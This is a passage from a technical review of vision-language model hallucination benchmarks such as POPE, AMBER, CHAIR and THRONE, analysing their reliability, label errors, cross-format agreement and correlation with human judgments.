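| Qwen-VL | 79.1% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XL | 82.1% | 43.9% | 81.2% | 59.6% |
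| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B | 83.3% | 46.0% | 49.9% | 1.2% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 83.1% | 47.9% | 36.8% | 49.9% |

Yan and colleagues attribute the low reliability to response bias, a tendency to favor one answer whatever the question. Otter and MiniGPT4-Llama2 fit this explanation well, since they answered "yes" to at least three quarters of the questions in both versions. MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B had the opposite bias, answering "yes" to about a fifth of the questions in each.

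However, the negated questions test whether a model can handle negation as well as whether it can see objects. The scores suggest that some models can't handle negation. Half the right answers are "yes," so a model that ignored the question would get about 50% right, however often it answered "yes." InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B got 36.8%, MiniGPT-v2 38.6% and Shikra-7B 40.1%. If all of InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B's replies counted as either "yes" or "no," it answered "yes" to about 63% of the questions where "no" was right and to only 37% of those where "yes" was right. We would expect this pattern from a model that often recognizes the object but overlooks the "not."

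The InstructBLIP results suggest the same thing. The three InstructBLIP models in the table use either Flan-T5 or Vicuna as their language model. All three had an accuracy of 82% to 83% on the original questions. On the negated ones, the Flan-T5 version lost one point, while the two Vicuna versions lost 33 and 46. Poor vision seems unlikely to explain this difference.

The 0.36 probably understates POPE's reliability under an ordinary rewording, such as "Can you see a dog in this picture?" It also isn't comparable with the caption figures, because Yan and colleagues made much smaller changes to the caption prompts. Still, the test exposed a weakness in POPE. Qwen-VL scored a respectable 79.1% on the original questions but answered "no" to almost every negated one, so its answers often denied both that an object was there and that it was absent. A POPE score is weak evidence of what such a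 model recognized in the image.

### Captions that shrink from 105 words to 10

Li and colleagues criticized CHAIR partly because its scores changed when they tested five early VLMs with two similar prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image." From the first prompt to the second, MiniGPT-4's captions grew from about 25 words to 116, and its CHAIRs rose from 9.5% to 31.5%. LLaVA's CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. On CHAIRi, LLaVA did slightly better than MultiModal-GPT with the first prompt and slightly worse with the second.

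InstructBLIP was the steadiest of the five, with captions of about eight words in both cases, but Yan and colleagues happened to choose prompts that produce very different captions from it. When they replaced "Describe the image." with "Provide a description of the image.", the captions of one InstructBLIP checkpoint shrank from 105 words to 10, and its CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 15.1% to 3.7%. Another checkpoint's captions shrank from 107 words to 11, and its score fell from 19.0% to 3.3%, which moved it from last place to third among the 18 checkpoints with caption scores.

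Some models changed in the other direction. Otter's captions grew from 47 words to 63, and its CHAIR score rose from 10.2% to 12.8%. For most models, though, neither length nor score changed much. LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions were 75 words long with one prompt and 71 with the other, and its CHAIR score was 7.5% both times.

AMBER's caption part has low reliability largely because of one model family. If we leave out the four InstructBLIP checkpoints and recalculate the correlation from the scores of the remaining 14, it rises from 0.53 to about 0.87, while POPE's rises only from 0.36 to about 0.39. A caption metric can therefore be fairly stable for models that keep to one style of description but very unreliable for those that switch between a one-line caption and a paragraph.

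This is less of a problem for mitigation research, because a typical paper tests LLaVA-1.5 with the same prompt before and after applying its method. But if the method shortens the descriptions, the score can improve because they are shorter, as InstructBLIP's did when the prompt changed.

### A ceiling of 0.44, and why it is only illustrative

With these figures we can apply Spearman's formula to a real pair of benchmarks. If POPE has a reliability of 0.36 and AMBER's caption part one of 0.53, the highest correlation we could expect between them is

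$$\sqrt{0.3563 \times 0.5333} \approx 0.44$$

An observed correlation of 0.40 between them would then be close to perfect agreement.

That conclusion would be too generous, because the ceiling depends on what we count as error. The ceiling is 0.44 if we count every effect of wording as error. That figure would apply to a study that gave POPE and AMBER new wordings each time, with changes as drastic as those Yan and colleagues made. Most researchers use the standard prompts. If we use the repeat reliabilities instead, the ceiling is about 0.97, and a correlation of 0.40 would look poor.

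Wording effects can also raise a correlation. If models that readily say "yes" also tend to write long captions, both tendencies would affect scores under standard prompts, and the observed correlation could exceed 0.44.

The estimates are also imprecise. POPE's 0.36 comes from 19 checkpoints. Even if we treat those as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, and they aren't independent, since several belong to the same family. Without the InstructBLIP checkpoints, the ceiling would be about 0.58. The calculation shows that wording could hide a good deal of agreement between formats, but we can't use it to correct a published correlation.

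### Wrong labels in POPE

A benchmark can give the same result every time and still be wrong if its answer key has errors. Yan and colleagues checked a sample of items and judged 84% to be valid in POPE and 90% in AMBER's yes/no part. The lowest share among the open-ended benchmarks was 74%. For captions, they checked whether the reference description contained errors or left out important objects. They attribute the problems in the two yes/no sets mainly to noise in COCO's labels. This makes sense for POPE, but less so for AMBER, whose images have new annotations.

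In *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people looked at all 500 images in POPE's standard COCO set and agreed on whether each object in the questions was present, absent or ambiguous. The results differed greatly between the two kinds of question.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (object present) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" (object absent) | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

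Most of the wrong "yes" labels involved a similar or related object. For example, COCO's annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley on a plate as broccoli. Wrong "no" labels usually involved something easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Averaged over both kinds of question, about 85% of the original labels are correct, close to the 84% that Yan and colleagues found in their much smaller sample.

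POPE's harder versions have more bad labels among their "no" questions. In the random version, 0.3% of these labels were wrong and 1.3% were ambiguous, compared with 2.2% and 7.3% in the adversarial version. The adversarial version asks about objects that usually occur with those in the picture, so an object labeled absent is more likely to be there and to have been missed by the annotator.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models on the original and revised benchmarks. The models were more recent than those in Yan and colleagues' study and included InternVL2.5, Ovis2 and LLaVA-OneVision. The table shows how some models' ranks changed, based on F1 averaged over the random, popular and adversarial versions.

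| Model | Yes rate on POPE | Rank on POPE | Rank on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4 | 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 7 | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 13 | 5 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

Across all 17 models, the correlation between the two rankings is about zero. The models' F1 scores on POPE ranged only from 85.7% to 90.1%, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Relabeling would probably disturb the ranking of the early models in Yan and colleagues' study much less, because their POPE accuracies ranged more widely, from about 55% to 83%.

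The models that dropped furthest in rank had answered "yes" more often than those that rose. If a picture of a scooter is labeled "motorcycle", a model that correctly answers "no" when asked about a motorcycle loses credit, and one that answers "yes" gains it. Most of the wrong labels were "yes" labels, so POPE favored models that tended to answer "yes".

Part of the change comes from removing questions, since Neuhaus and Hein dropped more "yes" questions as ambiguous than they corrected as wrong. The correct answer is "yes" for about 43% of the remaining questions, so Neuhaus and Hein warn that accuracy is harder to interpret on RePOPE than on the balanced original.

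### Asking about all 80 categories

The choice of questions also affects POPE scores. Even if we combine its random, popular and adversarial versions, POPE asks about at most 12 of COCO's 80 categories for any image. Kaul and colleagues wrote an exhaustive version, POPE-C, which asks about every category in each of 5,000 images, or 400,000 questions per model. All eleven of their models did worse on it. They give detailed figures for two versions of LLaVA:

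| Model | Precision, POPE | Precision, POPE-C | Recall, POPE | Recall, POPE-C | F1, POPE | F1, POPE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.9% | 58.7% | 90.8% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 69.7% |
| LLaVA-1.3 | 58.0% | 7.7% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 73.0% | 14.3% |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. But precision depends on the share of questions about absent objects. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, compared with nearly all of those in the exhaustive version, which asks about all 80 categories. An ordinary photograph contains only a few of these categories, so even a model that rarely makes a mistake will give many false "yes" answers in the exhaustive version.

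We can estimate how much of the fall this explains by assuming that a typical image contains three of the 80 categories. LLaVA-1.5's recall and precision on POPE-C then imply about 2.6 correct and 1.8 false "yes" answers per image, so the model falsely answers "yes" to about 2% of the 77 questions about absent objects. The same calculation gives 20% for POPE. For LLaVA-1.3, the rate falls from about 71% on POPE to 46% on POPE-C.

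Both models were therefore less likely to answer wrongly on each question about an absent object in the exhaustive test. POPE's popular and adversarial versions use absent objects chosen to seem plausible, whereas the full list includes many that hardly anyone would expect in the picture. Kaul and colleagues do have a point about the total number of false answers. On our assumption, LLaVA-1.3 accepted about 36 absent categories per image, whereas POPE could have recorded at most nine.

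Missing labels can't explain much of this. Neuhaus and Hein found that 0.3% of the "no" labels in the random version of POPE were wrong. At that rate, each image would have about 0.2 unlabeled objects among the 77, compared with 1.8 false answers per image for LLaVA-1.5 and 36 for LLaVA-1.3.

The two LLaVA versions differ by 13 F1 points on POPE and by 55 on its exhaustive version. The difference between two models' POPE scores therefore depends partly on which absent objects the questions cover, and how many.

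## Do the benchmarks agree on which models hallucinate, and on what?

LLaVA-1.5 scores well above LLaVA-1.3 on POPE, but the older model does better on captions. Kaul and colleagues had both models describe 5,000 COCO images. On average across the 80 object categories, 79.9% of the objects that LLaVA-1.3 named were present, compared with 69.9% for LLaVA-1.5.

LLaVA-1.3 hallucinated less than LLaVA-1.5 when describing images, but far more when asked whether specific objects were present. It named about 0.5 absent objects per description, compared with about 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5. When asked about every COCO category, LLaVA-1.3 said "yes" to about 36 absent ones per image, compared with about 1.8 for LLaVA-1.5. These figures assume, as before, that a typical image contains three of COCO's categories.

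### How THRONE reads a description

These caption figures come from THRONE, which Kaul and colleagues designed to detect what a description implies, whereas CHAIR only matches words. If a description says that a fruit display would attract shoppers, CHAIR counts the shoppers as people in the image. It also counts the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair.

THRONE instead passes the description to FLAN-T5, a family of open language models, and asks for each of the 80 categories whether such an object is in the image. FLAN-T5 never receives the image, so it must answer from the description alone. Three sizes of FLAN-T5 each answer three wordings of the question, giving nine answers per category. Unless all nine agree, THRONE ignores that category for that image. This removes 2% to 4% of the judgments for most VLMs and 8.5% for Otter-Image, the highest share.

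A comparison with the COCO labels then gives precision $P$, the share of named objects that are in the image, and coverage $R$. The main score combines them, with more weight on precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times P \times R}{0.25 \times P + R}$$

THRONE computes the score for each category and averages the results, so that common categories such as "person" don't dominate. A model can lose points for omitting objects as well as for inventing them.

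### Eleven early models

The eleven VLMs in the THRONE study each have a language model of about seven billion parameters. Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.2 between THRONE and POPE, and of 0.4 between THRONE and the exhaustive version of POPE. (A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

The table compares these values with the agreement between versions of THRONE. The second and third correlations are calculated from the published scores, and the intervals are approximate.

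| Comparison | What changes | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| THRONE on COCO and Objects365, one model excluded | images and categories | 0.90 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| The same, all eleven models | images and categories | 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.92 |
| THRONE in full and with POPE's selection of images and categories | selection | 0.80 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| THRONE and exhaustive POPE | format | 0.4 | −0.26 to 0.81 |
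| THRONE and POPE | format and selection | 0.2 | −0.45 to 0.71 |

These correlations are part of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The first three rows keep the format the same, so their correlations are closer to reliability estimates, while the last two compare different formats and test convergent validity. The correlations are higher within the same format than across formats, as we would expect if format itself strongly affected scores.

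Some of the disagreement between THRONE and POPE probably comes from the choice of objects rather than the format. In the third row, both scores use the same descriptions and the same language models to read them, but restricting THRONE to the kind of selection that POPE uses still lowered the correlation to 0.80. The choice of objects could also be why the exhaustive version of POPE agrees better with THRONE, although the difference between 0.2 and 0.4 means little with eleven models.

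Campbell and Fiske's second and third criteria require a second trait, such as coverage, to be measured in both formats. Much of that matrix is missing, because Kaul and colleagues publish coverage in captions for all eleven models but the corresponding yes/no figure for only two. On the captions alone, precision and coverage have a rank correlation of about −0.13. THRONE's main score therefore combines two properties that are barely correlated in these models, and we can't tell from its low correlation with POPE which of the two POPE fails to match.

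With eleven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.6 to differ significantly from zero. The interval for the correlation of 0.2 runs from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive, so near-perfect agreement is unlikely, but there may be no relationship. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the models were independent, and seven of the eleven belong to three families.

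Kaul and colleagues go further and write that the two forms of hallucination are "often anti-correlated," although the overall correlation is positive. Their main evidence is three pairs of models in which the newer one generally does better on POPE and worse on THRONE. The THRONE score fell by only 0.3 and 0.6 points in two of the pairs, but by almost ten from LLaVA-1.3 to LLaVA-1.5. When THRONE was run on images from Objects365 instead, none of the three newer models did worse than its predecessor. LLaVA-1.5 scored 2.5 points higher than LLaVA-1.3, which matches their order on POPE.

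### Eight models up to Qwen3-VL

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report results for more recent open models in *VOPE*. They had eight VLMs caption 5,000 COCO images and also list the models' scores on POPE and MMHal-Bench. They don't publish correlations, but readers can calculate some from the reported figures. Readers can also estimate the share of named objects absent from the image, which is essentially CHAIRi.

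| Model | Absent objects in captions | Errors on POPE | MMHal-Bench rating (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14.8% | 12.2% | 3.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 4.2 |
| Gemma3 | 15.8% | 15.4% | 3.6 |
| LLaMA3.2-Vision | 16.4% | 14.8% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 17.7% | 14.5% | 4.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.8% | 17.7% | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 18.3% | 21.6% | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29.3% | 22.1% | 2.1 |

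With all scores turned so that higher is better, the rank correlations are as follows:

| Formats | All eight models | Without LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions and POPE | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| POPE and MMHal-Bench | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Captions and MMHal-Bench | 0.24 | −0.14 |

Captions and POPE agree much better here than in the THRONE study. Their correlation is 0.76, just above the usual significance threshold of about 0.74 for eight models. But Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5 are almost tied on captions, and if rounding has put them in the wrong order, the correlation is 0.67, which is below the threshold.

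The benchmarks may have agreed less on the early models because some, like LLaVA-1.3, had an extreme tendency to answer "yes." Another possible reason is that THRONE's caption score includes coverage and the one in this table doesn't. The difference may also be chance, since the interval for the 0.76 correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.95 and overlaps widely with the interval for THRONE and POPE.

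MMHal-Bench agrees less with the other two tests, and most of that agreement is due to LLaVA-1.5, which comes last on all three and so raises every correlation. Among the other seven models, the MMHal-Bench and POPE rankings are nearly unrelated. Qwen2.5-VL does best on both captions and POPE but is tied for fifth on MMHal-Bench.

We can't attribute this to the judge alone, because most of the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench concern things other than whether objects exist, and its ratings also reward informative answers. With so few questions, a difference of 0.1 between two models could easily disappear on a new set. To isolate the judge's effect, researchers would need judge-scored questions about the same objects as those in POPE's questions.

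Correlations from smaller tables are less reliable. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark scores for five older models, including two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Across these models, CHAIRi and AMBER's version of CHAIR have a rank correlation of −0.30, although both count objects that captions mention but that aren't in the image. POPE correlates at 0.70 with AMBER's version and −0.50 with CHAIRi. With five models, only a perfect correlation would be statistically significant.

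Metrics for text-only hallucination often disagree too. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of metric using four datasets and 37 language models, and found mostly weak correlations. *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation* (Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2024) found that metrics based on word overlap generally did not correlate with metrics that test whether a reference text supports or contradicts a claim. In both studies, the metrics scored the same texts, so the disagreement comes from the scoring. CHAIR and POPE also elicit different behavior from the model, which is another reason for their results to disagree.

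### Models that deny what they wrote

Two benchmarks could rank models identically even if each model invented one set of objects in its captions and wrongly confirmed a different set when asked. To see whether the objects match, several researchers have compared a model's description of an image with its answers about the same image.

In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 images. A text-only language model extracted the objects from the descriptions, and LLaVA then looked at the image and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether each one was present. It answered "no" for about 10% of the objects it had mentioned. The researchers also combined the results of three object detectors into an estimate of whether each object was present. The objects that LLaVA denied tended to have lower estimates, so where the description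 and the answer disagreed, the answer was usually more accurate.

That 10% is a share of all the objects mentioned, most of which are real. Chen and colleagues asked only about the hallucinated ones. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 COCO images, used a CHAIR script to identify the objects that were not there, and asked the model whether each one was in the image. If it answered "no," they deleted the object from the caption. CHAIRs fell from 49.0% to 36.0% and CHAIRi from 14.3% to 9.3%.

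From the two CHAIRi values we can work out how many hallucinated objects the model denied. Of every 100 objects named, 14.3 were hallucinated. If the model denied $x$ of them, then

$$\frac{14.3 - x}{100 - x} = 0.093$$

which gives $x \approx 5.5$, or about 39% of the hallucinated objects. The model repeated its mistake for the other 61%.

The test asked only about absent objects, so a model that answered "no" to every question would have brought CHAIRi down to zero without looking at the image. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) checked both "yes" and "no" answers. They turned statements from model descriptions into yes/no questions and judged 100 answers per model by hand. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 94% of the time when it said that an object it had mentioned was absent, and 97% of the time when it confirmed an object. Results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B were similar.

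The answers were less dependable for other kinds of content. When LLaVA-1.5 answered "no", it was right 80% of the time about attributes and 77% of the time about relations. Its "yes" answers were right 82% and 74% of the time. These percentages are rough, because a hundred questions divided among three kinds of content leaves few for each. They still suggest that a contradiction is a good sign of an invented object but a weaker sign of a wrong color or position.

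### How often newer models contradict themselves

Long and colleagues ran the same kind of check on all eight of their models, asking about both real and absent objects. The next table, calculated from the rates they published, shows how often each model denied the presence of an object it had named in a caption.

| Model | Denied, object absent | Denied, object present |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-Vision | 17% | 1% |
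| Gemma3 | 29% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 37% | 4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 43% | 3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 44% | 6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 44% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 57% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 58% | 8% |

The figure for LLaVA-1.5 is close to the 39% from Chen and colleagues' test. Long and colleagues also ran LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, and the share was only about 25%. The rate of contradiction therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the model.

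Every model denied absent objects far more often than real ones, so the answers contain information that the captions did not use. But the models that denied more absent objects generally denied more real ones too, so part of the difference between models is how readily they say "no." The denial rates for absent objects are therefore not enough to conclude that the Qwen models recognize most of the objects they invented and LLaMA3.2-Vision hardly any.

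Signal detection theory has a standard way to separate the two. It converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and measures sensitivity as the distance between them, which doesn't depend on how readily the model says "no." By this measure, the eight models are similar, with values between about 1.4 and 1.7. LLaMA3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL differ by 41 percentage points in the share of their absent objects they denied, but by only about 0.25 in sensitivity.

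The results also depend on how the question is worded. Long and colleagues repeated the check on four models with a stricter question, whether the object was "physically depicted" in the image. With the same captions, LLaVA-1.5 denied about 56% of its absent objects, up from 37%, but also about 20% of its real ones, up from 4%. The stricter wording helped Qwen3-VL. It denied slightly fewer absent objects than before, but the share of real objects it denied fell from about 7% to 2–3%.

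### Stories about an image

Long and colleagues were mainly interested in tasks where a model is supposed to add things the image doesn't show. Besides captions, they asked models for guesses about what might have just happened in the scene and for stories about the image. A story about a parked car may well include a driver who isn't in the photograph, and CHAIR would count that driver as a hallucination.

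They therefore sort the objects a model names by whether the model then confirms that they are in the image. They treat confirmed objects as factual description and denied objects as imagination, so an absent object counts as a hallucination only if the model confirmed it.

For recent models, this changes the result considerably. In Qwen3-VL's captions, about 18% of the named objects were absent from the image, and in its stories about 31%. When asked, however, it said that about four fifths of the absent objects in its stories were not in the image. Among the objects it confirmed, the error rate was 9.0% for captions and 9.1% for stories. Qwen2.5-VL also denied about four fifths of the absent objects in its stories. Gemma3 denied 63% of those in its own stories, compared with 29% of those in its captions.

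LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, denied 39% of the absent objects it named in its stories and 37% of those in its captions. It also named about as many absent objects in both tasks, so asking for a story seems to have had little effect on what it hallucinated.

Long and colleagues also report a hallucination rate for imagination, defined as the share of denied objects that were actually in the image. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly mentioned books on a windowsill, then answered that no book was visible. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL was the worst of the eight models on captions, at 43.6%. The rate is hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL denied only 8% of the real objects it had named, but it named so few absent ones that these mistakes made up a large part of its denials. Wrongly denying a real object also doesn't fabricate anything. We can use the comparison between captions and stories without accepting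 this rate as a measure of hallucination.

### One disturbed ability or two failures?

There are two plausible explanations for a model that mentions a clock in a caption and then, when asked, says there isn't one. The model may have a single ability to recognize objects, with captions adding errors related to length and phrasing, and yes/no questions adding a bias toward one answer. Or it may fail in two separate ways, sometimes misperceiving the image and sometimes writing what usually comes next in such a description, whether or not it could have recognized that the object was absent. A yes/no question would detect the first failure but largely miss the second.

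*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* favors the second explanation for some hallucinations and attributes them to language priors, which are expectations about text that the model learned in training. In human-labeled captions from InstructBLIP, inaccurate content was more common toward the end, when the model had more of its own text to continue. When LLaVA-1.5 processed one of its own captions with and without the image, many of the token probabilities barely changed, although the paper shows this for a single image. Chen and colleagues and Han and colleagues explain the contradictions in much the same way.

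Contradictions between a model's captions and its later answers don't by themselves show that the two tasks test different abilities. A model with only one ability would also contradict itself if it made random errors. When researchers ask again about only the objects that the caption got wrong, some of the answers will be right because those objects were selected for the first error. This effect accounts for some of Chen and colleagues' 39%, but nobody knows how much.

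Selecting the errors from the other format would make captions look like the better test. Kaul and colleagues show an image on which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated differently in the two formats. Its caption described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a moving car and didn't mention a traffic light. When asked whether there was a traffic light, it wrongly said yes and placed the man near it. By the estimate at the start of this section, LLaVA-1.5 said yes to about twice as many absent objects per image as it mentioned in its captions. The comparison is uneven because the questions covered all 80 categories and a caption mentions only a few, but it means we can't assume a model is always more accurate when asked directly.

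Format can also affect scores when the model writes almost nothing. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *REVAL*, tested 26 VLMs on multiple-choice and true/false questions about what is in an image. Some, including GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat, scored over 20% higher on the multiple-choice questions. The two sets may not have been equally difficult, but habits of continuing a long text can hardly explain this difference. The gap is consistent with both formats measuring a single ability, with each format also affecting the scores.

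Evidence about attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input, points toward two kinds of failure. Long and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 paid less attention to the image when it mentioned objects it later denied than when it mentioned objects it later confirmed. In one case they show, the model invented people whom it later denied, and it paid little attention to the image as it did so. In another, it invented a bowl that it later confirmed, and its attention was concentrated on a different object, which it had apparently mistaken for a bowl. Attention is only an indirect sign of what a model relies on, but the first case looks like an error of writing and the second like an error of perception.

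Another result from the same study fits poorly with this division. If the objects that models denied came from expectations about what usually appears in such scenes, they should be especially typical. Long and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each absent object suited its image, and published the counts for six models. The absent objects that models confirmed when asked were more typical than those they denied. Depending on the model, 60% to 90% of the confirmed objects received the highest rating, compared with 37% to 55% of the denied ones. Expectations about the scene seem to influence yes/no answers as well as captions, which POPE's adversarial questions also suggest.

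The concentration of errors late in a caption also has more than one possible cause. *CLOSE* (2026) used a model's probability of answering "yes" to separate real from hallucinated objects in its own captions. This worked less well in the last fifth of a caption than in the first. With the same cutoff throughout, the method wrongly rejected 5% to 18% of the real objects in the first fifth and 30% to 50% in the last, probably because captions begin with prominent objects and end with small or partly hidden ones. If so, late hallucinations could arise partly because the objects are hard to see, as well as because the model relies more on its own text.

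*CLOSE* also provides the best evidence that models can fail at writing separately from perception. The researchers tested whether a model invents an object, such as a clock, because its earlier sentences lead it to judge that the object is there. They took hallucinated objects for which the model had answered "no" when asked about them alone, and asked again with the written caption included. Only 14% to 24% of the answers changed to "yes." If the original answers had been little better than guesses, a text that described the scene and led up to the object should have changed more of them. Most of these objects therefore seem to be ones that the model could recognize as absent but wrote anyway. Misperception remains the simpler explanation for hallucinations that a model confirms when asked, which were the majority for LLaVA-1.5.

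## Do the automatic scores match human judgment?

A score has criterion validity if it agrees with a standard that people already trust. For hallucination, that standard is usually the judgment of a person who checks the model's answer against the image. Yan and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgments for the six benchmarks whose reliability they had measured and for HQH, their own judge-scored benchmark. They sampled items from each benchmark, and people marked whether the models' answers contained anything inconsistent with the image. The table shows how closely the automatic scores followed the human results across models.

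| Benchmark | Automatic score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes/no accuracy | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes/no part | yes/no accuracy | 0.93 |
| AMBER, caption part | absent objects in captions | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | absent objects in captions | 0.68 |
| GAVIE | judge's rating | 0.79 |
| MMHal-Bench | judge's rating | 0.75 |
| HQH | judge's separate decisions | 0.96 |

The models were the same early open VLMs as in the reliability tests, with at most 20 checkpoints. Even if the checkpoints were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.9 for OpenCHAIR and from 0.5 to 0.9 for MMHal-Bench, so the order of the three lowest benchmarks could be due to chance. POPE's interval would be much narrower, from about 0.91 to 0.99.

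Two benchmarks can both match people and still disagree with each other, because people rated the answers that each benchmark had elicited. For POPE they checked replies to yes/no questions, and for AMBER's caption part they checked descriptions. Suppose that people had instead given each model one overall rating, and that both benchmarks had matched it this closely. The correlation between the two benchmarks would then have to be at least

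$$0.9634 \times 0.8774 - \sqrt{(1-0.9634^2)(1-0.8774^2)} \approx 0.72$$

There is no such minimum when separate answers get separate ratings. A careful person could confirm both that LLaVA-1.3 does worse than LLaVA-1.5 on yes/no questions and that it does better on descriptions.

### Errors in word matching

CHAIR's word matching makes mistakes that a human reader wouldn't, as with the "seat" in "toilet seat." To estimate how often this happens, Kaul and colleagues compared CHAIR and THRONE with human judgment on 165 descriptions. For each of eleven models, they sampled ten descriptions where the two metrics disagreed and five where they agreed.

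| Descriptions | Share of all descriptions | Wrong judgments, CHAIR | Wrong judgments, THRONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics agree | 70% | 4 of 157 | 4 of 157 |
| Metrics disagree | 30% | 111 of 477 | 30 of 376 |

Kaul and colleagues estimate that 8.8% of CHAIR's judgments and 4.3% of THRONE's are wrong, which they report as precisions of 91% and 96%. They weight the error rates by the share of descriptions, which slightly understates CHAIR's error rate because CHAIR makes more judgments per description where the metrics disagree. Weighting by the number of judgments instead raises CHAIR's error rate to about 11% and leaves THRONE's at about 4%.

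THRONE's most common errors come from COCO's category definitions. For example, COCO's "tv" category includes computer monitors, but a language model given a description of a monitor marks TV as absent. A few hand-written rules could fix such mismatches. CHAIR's errors are harder to fix because the script would have to interpret the sentence.

An error rate of 9% would affect a ranking only if it differed between models. Seven of the eight models in Long and colleagues' study were within 3.5 percentage points of one another in the share of absent objects they named, so modest differences in the error rate could reorder them.

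Caption metrics differ from human ratings partly because they count different errors. CHAIR and OpenCHAIR count only objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain, while Yan and colleagues' raters also marked wrong colors, actions and positions. Yan and colleagues consider this the main reason caption metrics fall short of human ratings. It doesn't explain why OpenCHAIR matched human ratings less well than AMBER, even though OpenCHAIR covers more kinds of object.

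Cruder word matching can fail completely. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI scored detailed captions from 14 VLMs with one to four billion parameters in two ways. The first score was the share of a caption's content words that also appeared in human reference captions. For the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 split each caption into factual claims and checked them against the same references. The two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.02). Qwen3.5-4B came last by word matching and first by Claude's checks. Its captions averaged more than 5,000 characters and included words from its reasoning, such as "identify" and "analysis," which word matching counted as unsupported. CHAIR is less vulnerable to this because it ignores words outside its list of COCO objects.

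### What yes/no scoring leaves out

POPE's scoring checks only for "yes" or "no," but some models also explain their answers. Yan and colleagues often saw a correct answer followed by an analysis that contradicted it or described something that wasn't in the image. POPE marks such a reply as correct even though a person marks it as a hallucination.

Since the correlation is 0.96, these cases can't have changed the ranking of the early models much. But those models were easy to tell apart. Neuhaus and Hein relabeled POPE, which was also a kind of human check, and the ranking of newer models with similar scores changed substantially. The 0.96 is therefore good evidence that POPE can separate weak models from strong ones on its own questions, but not that it can rank models that all do well.

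### Ratings from a judge

MMHal-Bench and GAVIE correlate less with human ratings than the yes/no tests do. Random noise in the judge's ratings explains only a little of this gap. MMHal-Bench has a repeat reliability of 0.88, so by Spearman's formula it could correlate with error-free human ratings at up to $\sqrt{0.88} \approx 0.94$. Correcting for the noise raises its correlation only from 0.75 to 0.80.

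Yan and colleagues think grading the degree of hallucination is too difficult for current language models. The MMHal-Bench scale also gives informative answers higher scores, whereas the human raters marked only whether an answer contradicted the image. So even a judge that applied the scale perfectly would disagree with the raters on some answers.

Judges often do better when they only have to decide whether an answer contains a hallucination. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. But results depend heavily on the judge model. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of VLMs that interpret satellite and aerial images, compared three judges with human labels on the same 100 answers. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 95%, Qwen3-max on 75% and Gemini-3-pro on 67%. In a majority vote of the three, the two weaker judges could outvote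 GPT-5.2.

Human annotators also disagree with each other sometimes. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators who checked claims in AI-generated search answers agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both labeled. Three AI judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with the other on 90% to 95%. A judge that agrees with one annotator 90% of the time may be about as good as a second annotator.

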